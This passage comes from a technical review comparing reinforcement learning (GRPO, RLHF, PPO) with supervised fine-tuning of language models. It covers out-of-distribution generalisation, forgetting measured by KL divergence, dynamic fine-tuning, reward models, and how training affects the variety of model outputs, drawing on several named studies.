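Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers to the range of solution methods those answers contain. A language model labelled the methods in each answer and found 138 kinds, including modular arithmetic, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few methods account for most of the labels, and many are rare. When only methods that appear at least 100 times are counted, the answers GRPO sampled during training covered 137, eight answers per problem from the finished GRPO model covered 132, and one answer per problem covered 101. Hou and colleagues suggest that a method which is rare in mathematics solutions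 may be what a planning or science question needs.

To test this, the researchers trained one model on answers that used only the common methods and another on the full range. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. The second used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Use rose by only 21 per cent, but the share in correct answers more than doubled, from 9 to 20 per cent. Most of the increase in correct answers therefore needs another explanation, such as the second model being more accurate in general or better at formatting. The experiment shows that including rare methods in the training data leads a model to use them more, but it is weaker evidence that they cause the better OOD scores.

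The paper also proves a theorem about a much simpler model, a single attention layer that takes one training step. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each solution method, and each method has its own cue in the prompt. SFT sees one method often and the rest rarely. Both SFT and reinforcement learning then do well on familiar questions, which contain a mixture of cues. A new question contains the cue for a single method. Reinforcement learning gets it wrong with a probability of order $1/K^3$, whichever method it is. For SFT, the result depends on $p$, the method's share of the training answers:

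- if $p \geq 1/\log K$, SFT's error is also of order $1/K^3$;
- if $p \leq 1/K$, SFT is right at most half the time.

With 1,000 methods, the thresholds are about 14 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

According to the theorem, reinforcement learning might generalise better because its reward counts every correct method equally, while SFT favours whatever is common in its data. The theorem explains less convincingly why more data lets SFT catch up. Its condition concerns a method's share of the answers, and taking eight answers per problem instead of one from the same source doesn't change the expected share. Since the shares add up to one, no more than six of the 1,000 methods could reach 14 per cent anyway. The theorem also favours reinforcement learning by crediting it with the probability of every correct answer at once, whereas a real run can reward a rare method only after sampling it.

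### The best SFT data came from reinforcement learning

These results show that SFT can teach a model what another model learned through reinforcement learning, but they don't show that a developer could have done without reinforcement learning. In the mix on which SFT outscored GRPO, nine in ten answers came from a model already trained with GRPO. When all 138,000 answers came from the teacher, SFT scored 36.7, almost eight points lower than with the mix.

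The same reply applies to the worked reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. To produce it, they trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on each task, sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. Ren and colleagues used a finished reasoning model as their teacher, and got similar results from DeepSeek-R1, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

The objection still partly holds. The bare Sokoban answers came from an ordinary search program, without any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuned on them with varied instructions, Qwen scored 84 to 92 per cent on renamed commands, compared with 55 to 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. The prompts had caused the dataset's earlier failure on renamed commands.

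The most informative missing comparison is SFT on correct answers sampled from Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning, with as many correct answers per problem as GRPO saw. If this SFT model matched GRPO on the OOD tests, the benefit of reinforcement learning would amount to filtering the model's own answers. If it did worse, something about learning from a model that keeps improving must matter. Reinforcement learning generates its own data during training, so the data is partly a product of the method, and no experiment can separate the two completely.

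### What a matched test of RLHF would require

None of this shows how SFT with matched data would compare with RLHF on summaries or conversation. There are hints that data matters at least as much there. In the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, SFT on a teacher's news summaries beat PPO trained on Reddit, although only the SFT model had seen news articles. A fair test with a learned reward model could go as follows:

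1. Start both methods from the same SFT checkpoint and give them the same prompts, with equally varied wording. In the instruction-following comparison by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF had four times as many instructions as SFT.
2. Record how many answers the RLHF run samples for each prompt.
3. Sample the same number from the starting checkpoint, let the same reward model choose among them, and train an SFT model on the chosen answers.
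4. Train a second SFT model on answers from the finished RLHF model, to find out how much SFT can absorb.
5. Choose the amount of training on held-out ID data, repeat each run with several random seeds, and publish OOD scores from the whole run.
6. Have people judge the answers, or a model that had no part in the reward, and adjust for length.

The third step is harder than in mathematics. A reward model's scores are only relative, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off, such as the best of every eight. A strict cut-off gives SFT better examples on average, but it also selects answers that the reward model scores too highly, a weakness RLHF shares. Adding the low-scoring answers, as Hou and colleagues did with wrong solutions, would probably help less, because a summary with made-up facts has less worth imitating than a wrong solution, which can contain many sound steps.

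## Why might reinforcement learning generalise better?

The proposed explanations concern how far training moves the model, whose answers it trains on, how strongly it learns from unlikely words, whether answers are easier to judge than to write, and which examples it learns from. Several could be true at once. Most of the tests used an automatic check as the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

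### Staying close to the starting model

Most tasks have many good solutions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the ones a model already tends to produce, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever one the training example contains. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning therefore ends up closer to the starting model and forgets less of what that model could do.

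Researchers tested this on a small network trained to label pictures of digits and clothing. A digit's label only had to be correctly odd or even, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

Suppose the network starts by giving each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 for that picture, and each odd label 0.02. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each even label 0.2, and its KL divergence from the starting distribution is log(0.2/0.18), or about 0.11. One of the SFT runs taught the network to call every even digit "0". That is also always correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.18), or about 1.7. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the correct parity, so nothing pushed the network towards "0".

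Across roughly 500 runs each of SFT and reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fitted both methods. The curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting when they averaged the divergence over the starting model's answers. Averaging over the trained model's answers, as the RLHF penalty does, gave 93 per cent. The size of the change in the network's parameters accounted for at most 58 per cent.

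The researchers also calculated the closest correct distribution for each picture and used it to generate SFT labels. The model trained on these labels forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Another SFT model, trained on labels from a reinforcement learning model, forgot roughly as much as the model that produced them. In this setting, then, forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the training algorithm.

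The pattern was weaker in a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, where the curve accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. SFT also had only one answer per question, written by another model, while GRPO sampled 64, so some of the difference may come from the data.

This explanation covers how a model keeps skills it already has. Shenfeld and colleagues measured losses on unrelated benchmarks, so a model that never changed would have done perfectly. Closeness to the starting model can help explain why SFT destroyed an existing ability in the navigation task of Chu and colleagues. It doesn't explain why an ability would improve, as programming did when Huan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on mathematics.

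In the usual RLHF recipe, closeness to the starting model can't explain why RLHF scores higher than SFT on new inputs. RLHF starts from the SFT model, so the KL penalty keeps it close to a model that SFT has already changed. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty to hold the RLHF model closer to the SFT model, performance fell.

### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two obvious ways: the model trains on its own answers, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods:

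| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from other models | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| The model's own current answers | "1–0 Reinforce" | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on whatever correct answers the model currently produces. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. On this task, the protection against forgetting came from training on the model's own answers.

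An older argument for such training comes from research on imitation in robots and games. SFT trains a model to continue text that someone else wrote, but when the model answers a real prompt, it has to continue its own. After a mistake, the rest of the answer builds on text unlike the training examples, which makes further mistakes more likely, a problem called compounding error. Even if the chance of a first mistake is 1 per cent per word, a 100-word answer will contain at least one mistake about 63 per cent of the time.

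In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial imitation, an alternative to plain copying. The learner acts for itself while a second component learns to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and the learner trains to remove the difference. In earlier experiments, this method nearly matched an expert at simulated walking after a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, while plain copying did not.

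The mathematical results concern tasks with $|S|$ possible situations, $N$ demonstrations and $H$ steps. Ignoring constants, and until each bound reaches its ceiling, the learner's loss relative to the expert is at most:

| Method | Bound | If the task is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ | Four times the loss |
| Adversarial imitation, hardest tasks | $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}$ | Twice the loss |
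| Adversarial imitation, tasks that a wrong move ends | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}$ | No change |

The last row shows the new result. In such tasks, the learner can work out the right move in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, because a wrong move leads to a state the expert never reaches.

The result is more about recovering from one's own mistakes than about coping with new prompts, because the learner met the situations its mistakes led to while practising. A model that practises on Reddit posts never meets a news article. The proofs also cover small control problems, not language models. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the argument applies to language models at all, since a language model can't delete a wrong word and so has little opportunity to recover.

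Models that reason at length can write that they have made a mistake and try again. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the skill of producing a solution from that of deciding whether to keep it. A reward for the final answer gives both skills equal weight. But in a loss that is summed over words, such as the one used in supervised fine-tuning, a solution contributes hundreds of terms and the decision to keep it perhaps one. On arithmetic problems, they found that reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the solutions.

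They also cite an experiment in which SFT models corrected a wrong first answer only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, however many corrections the training examples contained. But Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning eventually taught a model to check its work and stop, so the failure isn't inevitable. And in the arithmetic experiments, the main limit on performance on unfamiliar problems was the ability to produce solutions, which reinforcement learning had improved less.

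### Teaching a model to say what it does not believe

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that SFT can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a training example pairs a question about who designed a certain bridge with the engineer's name. If the model has already learned the name, SFT teaches it to report what it has learned. If it hasn't, SFT still raises the probability of the name, and the model may learn the more general habit of naming somebody whether or not it has learned the answer. The person who wrote the example can't easily tell which of these the model will learn.

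Reinforcement learning can take account of which questions the model can answer, because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores -1. Guessing then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time, so a model that can predict its own errors to some extent can learn to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. This would help more on unfamiliar questions, where the model is wrong more often.

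The argument depends on the reward model giving false answers low scores. If it rewards confident false answers, training could teach the model to make answers up. Kirk and colleagues say Goldberg's hypothesis still needed an experimental test, and their own win rates don't test it. A good test would first find out which facts the starting model knows, then compare how often SFT and RLHF models make up answers about the rest.

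### How strongly unlikely words count

Another explanation starts from the mathematics of the update. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. SFT raises the log probability of one example answer $y^*$. Writing this as an average over the model's own answers gives

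$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The two expressions match if the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for the example answer and zero for any other. SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that grows as the example becomes less likely. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame this factor for SFT's weak generalisation. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability:

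$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right] \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y^*_t$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a constant.

| Probability of the example | Reward implied by SFT | Average weight in SFT | Average weight in dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
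| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

If SFT is treated as reinforcement learning, an answer that the model would sample only once in a hundred attempts gets a reward of 100, which averages out to a weight of 1. Real SFT doesn't sample answers, and never makes an update a hundred times too large for this reason. SFT gives equal weight to likely and unlikely examples, while ordinary reinforcement learning rarely produces the unlikely ones and so learns little from them.

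Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

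Dynamic fine-tuning, which changes one factor in the SFT loss, roughly doubled the score in some cases. The benchmarks were all mathematics, so these results provide little evidence about larger distribution shifts. In a more relevant test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on highly rated answers to 10,000 general prompts and then tested on programming. Its HumanEval score fell from 62.2 to 54.9 with SFT but rose to 67.7 with dynamic fine-tuning.

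Some of the mathematics gain may come from random sampling. The models picked each token at random according to its probability, so they could pick an unlikely, wrong token at any point. Dynamic fine-tuning pushes probabilities towards the extremes, which would reduce such errors even in a model that had learned no more mathematics. Scores from always choosing the most likely token would help to show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

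The derivation also doesn't fully match the method. It concerns the probability of a whole answer, which is tiny. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is less than one in a billion. When Wu and colleagues weighted by the probability of whole answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8, no better than before training. Weighting worked well only when done token by token. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) justifies the method differently, by proving that dynamic fine-tuning maximises a closer lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than SFT does. But a closer bound doesn't guarantee better answers to new inputs.

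Another of their experiments comes close to the comparison missing from the studies of data. They sampled four answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any fine-tuning and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. Ordinary SFT on these answers scored 24.0, PPO 28.7, GRPO 32.0 and dynamic fine-tuning 35.4. SFT on the starting model's correct answers therefore did not match reinforcement learning, at least on mathematics. Dynamic fine-tuning outperformed GRPO without sampling new answers during training, which suggests that the weighting matters too.

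Giving less weight to unlikely tokens makes it harder for a model to learn anything surprising, because that requires learning unlikely tokens. On factual questions from Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off across eight models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that play down unlikely tokens did better when the starting model was already strong, while the ordinary SFT loss did better when the starting model was weak. Like the KL account, this explanation therefore applies best to abilities that the model already partly has.

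### Judging may be easier than writing

RLHF first trains a reward model to judge answers, then uses it to train the language model to write them. The extra step is puzzling in one respect, because the reward model is trained only on human comparisons and can't add information to them. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, using a reward model gives the same result as training the language model directly on the comparisons.

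Their theorem compares RLHF with fitting the language model directly to the preferences, as DPO does. In the simplest version, the reward models under consideration are exactly those of the form $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some language model $\pi$ that training could produce. Let $\hat\pi$ be the one that fits the preferences best. The reward model's training then finds $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers, in place of the KL penalty, gives each answer a probability proportional to

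$$\exp\left(\hat r(x,y)\right) = \hat\pi(y \mid x),$$

which is the model that direct fitting would have found. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and that both kinds of model can represent the same judgements. The version with a KL penalty also assumes that the ideal language model is among those that training can reach.

The results were different in real training. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on the Reddit summaries and human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained an "offline" model with DPO directly on the human pairs, and an "online" model with DPO on new pairs. For each post, the current model wrote 25 summaries, a reward model trained on the same human preferences ranked them, and the best and worst formed the new pair. Online training scored 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the preference data or only a fraction of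 it.

RLHF and supervised fine-tuning took the same number of training steps, so a difference in step count cannot explain why RLHF generalised better. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training hardly helped, which makes it a little less likely that extra prompts explain RLHF's lead in the instruction-following experiments of Kirk and colleagues.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If training finds simple rules more readily than complicated ones, a reward model can learn a decent rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that are best according to some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible language models. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at choosing among the language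 model's summaries as a reward model of the same size as the language model.

If the hypothesis is right, online training should have no advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training added about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary, because judging a summary by that measure requires already knowing the human one.

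Neither test isolates the proposed cause. Errors can hardly compound in a two-word summary, so the compounding-error explanation predicts the same result. In the ROUGE-L case, a learned reward model probably can't predict the human's wording for a new post, and training against an inaccurate reward model should fail whichever explanation is correct.

Unlike most of the other explanations, this one has been tested with a reward learned from human preferences. But the experiments compared two forms of preference training, not RLHF with SFT, and the "out-of-distribution" tests used new kinds of answer to the same kind of post as in training. To explain better summaries of news, one would also have to show that a simple rule learned from Reddit still holds for news. The reward model's good accuracy on news in earlier work suggests that it might.

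### What changes inside the network

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the advantage in the models' internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either GRPO with answer checks or SFT on a larger model's solutions. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which breaks down the activity of several models into a shared set of patterns called features.

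SFT created many features that the starting model hardly had, and most of the strongest appeared early in training and stayed. Reinforcement learning created fewer, and the strongest ones kept changing during training. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to its starting point. However, SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher, which could explain much of the difference.

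To find features that might cause generalisation, the researchers took questions outside mathematics that the reinforcement learning model got right and the starting model got wrong. They selected the features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on these questions, and kept those that appeared in all five tests. That left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

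They then intervened, switching the features off in the reinforcement learning model and turning them up in the starting model. These are the results for the smaller model, on the selected questions only:

| Test | Right answers lost when switched off | Wrong answers corrected when turned up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 36.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 21.2% | 21.2% |
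| SciQ | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The features clearly affect the answers, but the choice of questions makes the effects hard to interpret. The reinforcement learning model originally got every selected question right and the starting model got every one wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the first model's score and raise the second's. On a question with four options, switching from a wrong answer to another option at random gives the right answer a third of the time, which is close to several figures in the last column. The larger model's 55.6 per cent on SciQ is harder to explain as random switching. It would be useful to switch off the same number of randomly chosen features as a control, and to test on all the questions.

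The overall scores also suggest that there was sometimes little generalisation to explain. On CommonsenseQA, the larger model scored 77.6 before training, 76.1 after reinforcement learning and 30.1 after SFT, so reinforcement learning's 46-point lead came entirely from SFT's loss. The smaller model rose from 20.1 to 50.5, but its starting score was about what guessing among five options would produce. The researchers conclude from the interventions that the starting model already had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. If so, the features may help the model apply existing knowledge in the test's format rather than reason in a new way.

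### Learning from examples of medium difficulty

Reinforcement learning may also generalise better because it filters out unhelpful examples. With GRPO and an answer check, a problem contributes nothing when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, since none is better than the average. If the model solves a problem half the time, more than 99 per cent of sets of eight attempts will include both successes and failures. If it solves the problem 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of sets will. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT uses every example.

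Researchers working on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, proposed this explanation in February 2026. Some related evidence comes from text. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in a synthetic task, SFT caused overfitting and forgetting when the training data were too easy or too difficult. Dynamic fine-tuning was less sensitive to difficulty and had a smaller generalisation gap, though it had trouble fitting very complex data.

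Experiments by Hou and colleagues count against problem selection as the main cause in mathematics. Their largest SFT datasets included the problems on which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed, and SFT still matched GRPO on other subjects. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to rare solution methods instead.

Selection by difficulty also works differently in RLHF. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so almost every prompt contributes to training. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, so two answers scoring 3.0 and 3.1 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two answers scoring 1 and 5. If RLHF does generalise better than SFT, selection by difficulty is probably not the reason.

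### What best-of-N can separate

Best-of-N involves no reinforcement learning, so if it improves on SFT as much as RLHF does, RLHF's advantage can be explained without the form of the update, training on the model's own answers or the choice of examples.

Best-of-16 sampling can't separate the effect of the reward model's judgement from the effect of staying close to the SFT model, because the SFT model generates every candidate answer. Choosing the best of 16 gives a distribution of answers whose KL divergence from the SFT model is at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8 nats.

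| Explanation | Could it apply to best-of-N? | Tested with a learned reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close to the start | Yes | Only by varying the KL penalty, which gave no support |
| Training on the model's own answers | No | Partly, in online against offline DPO |
| Not teaching false confidence | Only if the reward model penalises it | No |
| Less weight on unlikely words | No | No |
| Judging is easier than writing | Yes | Yes, on familiar prompts |
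| Examples of medium difficulty | No | No |

In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT answers (best-of-16) beat RLHF at summarisation, so the reward model's ability to rank answers could account for all of RLHF's lead over SFT on that task. RLHF beat best-of-16 at instruction following, which suggests that training added something, although the extra instructions used in RLHF might fully explain that win. The comparison also depends on N, since the reward model would have more answers to choose from if N were 64. A win for best-of-N shows that the reward model's ranking ability carries over to new inputs, but not that the language model has acquired this ability through RLHF.

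## Does RLHF make answers less varied?

RLHF usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike than SFT does. Win rates don't measure this, because the judge sees only one of the model's answers to each prompt. A model that always gives the same good summary of a post scores as well as one that could write sixteen different, equally good summaries.

Someone who wants one summary of a news article doesn't need varied answers, but a novelist asking for plot ideas does, and so does a safety team generating test prompts that might make a model misbehave. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice when variety matters, although RLHF scored higher on new inputs. Best-of-N also depends on variety, since extra samples don't help if they all repeat the first.

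### How to measure variety

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Let $O_i$ be the 16 answers to prompt $i$, let $o_i$ be the first of them, and let $D$ be any measure of how varied a set of texts is. They calculated two scores:

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D(\{o_1, \dots, o_{500}\}).$$

A model gets a low per-input score when its answers to the same prompt are similar, and a low across-input score when its answers to different prompts are similar, for instance when every summary starts with the same phrase.

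They used three versions of $D$:

- Distinct word sequences: the share of all sequences of one to five words that are different from each other, with a correction so that long answers aren't penalised.
- Embedding distance: Sentence-BERT, a small language model, converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between these lists.
- Logical variety: another model judges whether sentences from different answers imply or contradict each other. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

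Two invented pairs of sentences show how the measures differ. The second column counts only two-word sequences.

| Pair | Distinct word pairs | Embedding distance | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He feels anxious about meeting her" / "The thought of seeing her makes him nervous" | 12 of 12 | Small | No |
| "The date is at the beach" / "The date is at the cinema" | 6 of 10 | Fairly small | Yes |

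More variety isn't always better. If the second pair came from two summaries of the same post, at least one summary would be wrong.

### Nearly the same summary every time

The clearest figures come from the largest OPT model in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments:

| Measure | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
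| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical variety | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.44 | −0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post. It scored 0.07 on distinct word sequences, while sixteen copies of one summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06. But its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's.

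For LLaMA 7B, the main model in the study, outputs for each input also became much less varied on the first two measures, but not on logical variety. Across inputs, its RLHF summaries were slightly more alike than its SFT summaries. Kirk and colleagues describe this as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the prompt. The OPT results give this only limited support. In the smallest model, the average across-input variety score was 0.46 for RLHF and 0.64 for SFT, but the difference shrank as model size increased and vanished in the largest. The smallest model's reward model also did no better than guessing, so its narrow output may be weak evidence about RLHF that works.

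With LLaMA, best-of-16 summaries were about as varied across inputs as SFT summaries, or more varied, on the first two measures. Choosing answers with a reward model therefore doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts alike. Kirk and colleagues did not publish per-input scores for best-of-16, which would have required 256 samples for each prompt.

In early tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that the measures of variety work poorly on long answers, and RLHF's answers were longer. Their evidence for a trade-off between robustness and variety therefore comes from summarisation, while RLHF's one clear advantage in robustness was in instruction following.

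### The KL penalty did not restore variety

In theory, a stronger KL penalty could make answers more varied, because with a very large penalty the ideal solution of the RLHF objective is close to the SFT model, whose answers are varied.

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA to summarise with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger penalties made the summaries less varied and generally lowered the win rates. In the ideal solution, stronger penalties would make the summaries more varied, so training with strong penalties probably ended far from that solution. Kirk and colleagues do not explain why.

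*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the expected result on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 made the model's answers more varied and lowered their reward scores. The earlier experiment covered a much wider range of coefficients, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a developer can't rely on the penalty to control variety.

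### Imitation can narrow output even more

Karouzos and colleagues applied the same three kinds of measure to summaries from Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT on Reddit data, the per-input embedding distance was 0.46. It fell to 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO, neither of which uses reinforcement learning. By this measure, ORPO reduced variety by almost a third without improving the summaries, since its win rates hardly differed from SFT's.

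Pseudo-labelling, which trains the smaller model on a larger teacher's news summaries, produced the least varied output. With offline methods, embedding distance fell to 0.07 or 0.08, and the score for distinct word sequences fell from 0.86 to 0.51. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, with embedding distances of 0.22 and 0.25. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training the model on its own answers keeps it from fully adopting the teacher's habits.

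One of those habits was writing summaries to a template. A model trained with DPO on the teacher's data opened its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology with "The article discusses", then went on to what the author describes or the article suggests. The template appeared in about 10 per cent of the pseudo-labelled summaries and 10.5 per cent of the teacher's own, but only about 0.2 per cent of human ones. The judge didn't penalise it, since each summary reads well on its own.

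GRPO's result suggests that high scores don't require such narrow output. With the teacher's data, GRPO's win rate on news was similar to the offline methods', but its summaries were about three times as varied, measured by embedding distance.

### Counting only good answers

Random strings of words are extremely varied and useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count variety only among answers that meet a standard of quality. For programs, their score is

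$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}.$$

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, and 10 are valid, of which 9 are distinct. Its score is 9/32, or 28 per cent. If a preference-tuned model also writes 32 programs, and 20 are valid, of which 12 are distinct, it scores 38 per cent, even though more of its valid programs are duplicates.

The researchers sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. Each prompt described a program's inputs but not what the program should do with them. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, even if it did something pointless. Two programs counted as different if any of their outputs differed.

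They also tested models on 100 creative writing prompts. A language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity between pairs of stories. The score multiplied the two stories' quality by how different they were.

The table compares models trained with reinforcement learning to their SFT versions, using effect sizes (Cohen's d). An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Positive values favour reinforcement learning, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

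| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Variety among good answers | +2.49 | +2.76 |
| Distinct word sequences | −1.20 | +3.60 |
| Difference in content, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |

For programs, reinforcement learning produced more duplicates among the valid answers, but it produced so many more valid answers that the number of distinct ones still rose. This corrects the raw scores, which count broken programs towards variety.

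The result for stories is less certain, because the scores in the paper's appendix don't seem to match it. Reinforcement learning leads in only four of the nine matched comparisons listed there. In one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model's quality score rises from 58.6 to 90.7 while the difference between its stories falls from 60.2 to 24.8. The gain in quality roughly cancels out the loss of variety, so the combined score barely changes, from 19.8 to 19.0.

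These comparisons also don't test RLHF directly, because the reinforcement learning models all came from the Tulu 3 family, which was trained with DPO and then RLVR. On programs, they had about the same quality-adjusted variety as models that had stopped at DPO (effect size −0.14). Their advantage over SFT therefore probably came mostly from DPO, although DPO showed no significant advantage over SFT when the comparison included the older Tulu 2 models.

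### Does narrower output cause better generalisation?

Reducing variety could by itself improve scores on new inputs. Suppose an SFT model writes a good summary of an unfamiliar article two times in three. If RLHF only made the model write its most common kind of summary every time, its win rate would rise wherever that summary was good, without any new skill. To test this, researchers could make the SFT model's sampling less random until its answers were as alike as the RLHF model's, then compare win rates.

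The evidence suggests that giving less varied answers is neither sufficient nor entirely necessary for a model to generalise well. In the KL experiment, models with less varied summaries generally did worse. Other researchers have rewarded variety directly during training and kept or improved performance on new inputs.

Sun and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to RLHF. As the model writes, a small network predicts the internal representation that will follow each new token. A large prediction error means that the text is unfamiliar, and the model then gets extra reward if it chose a token other than its most likely one. The network learns during training, so the bonus shrinks when the model repeats the same text.

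They trained four models on general instructions and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of questions they treat as out-of-distribution. The first three columns of figures give per-input embedding distance on familiar prompts, calculated here from the published similarities. The last two give MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4.

| Model | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with bonus | MT-Bench, RLHF | MT-Bench, with bonus |
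|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 5.35 | 5.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 5.75 | 5.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 5.98 | 6.08 |

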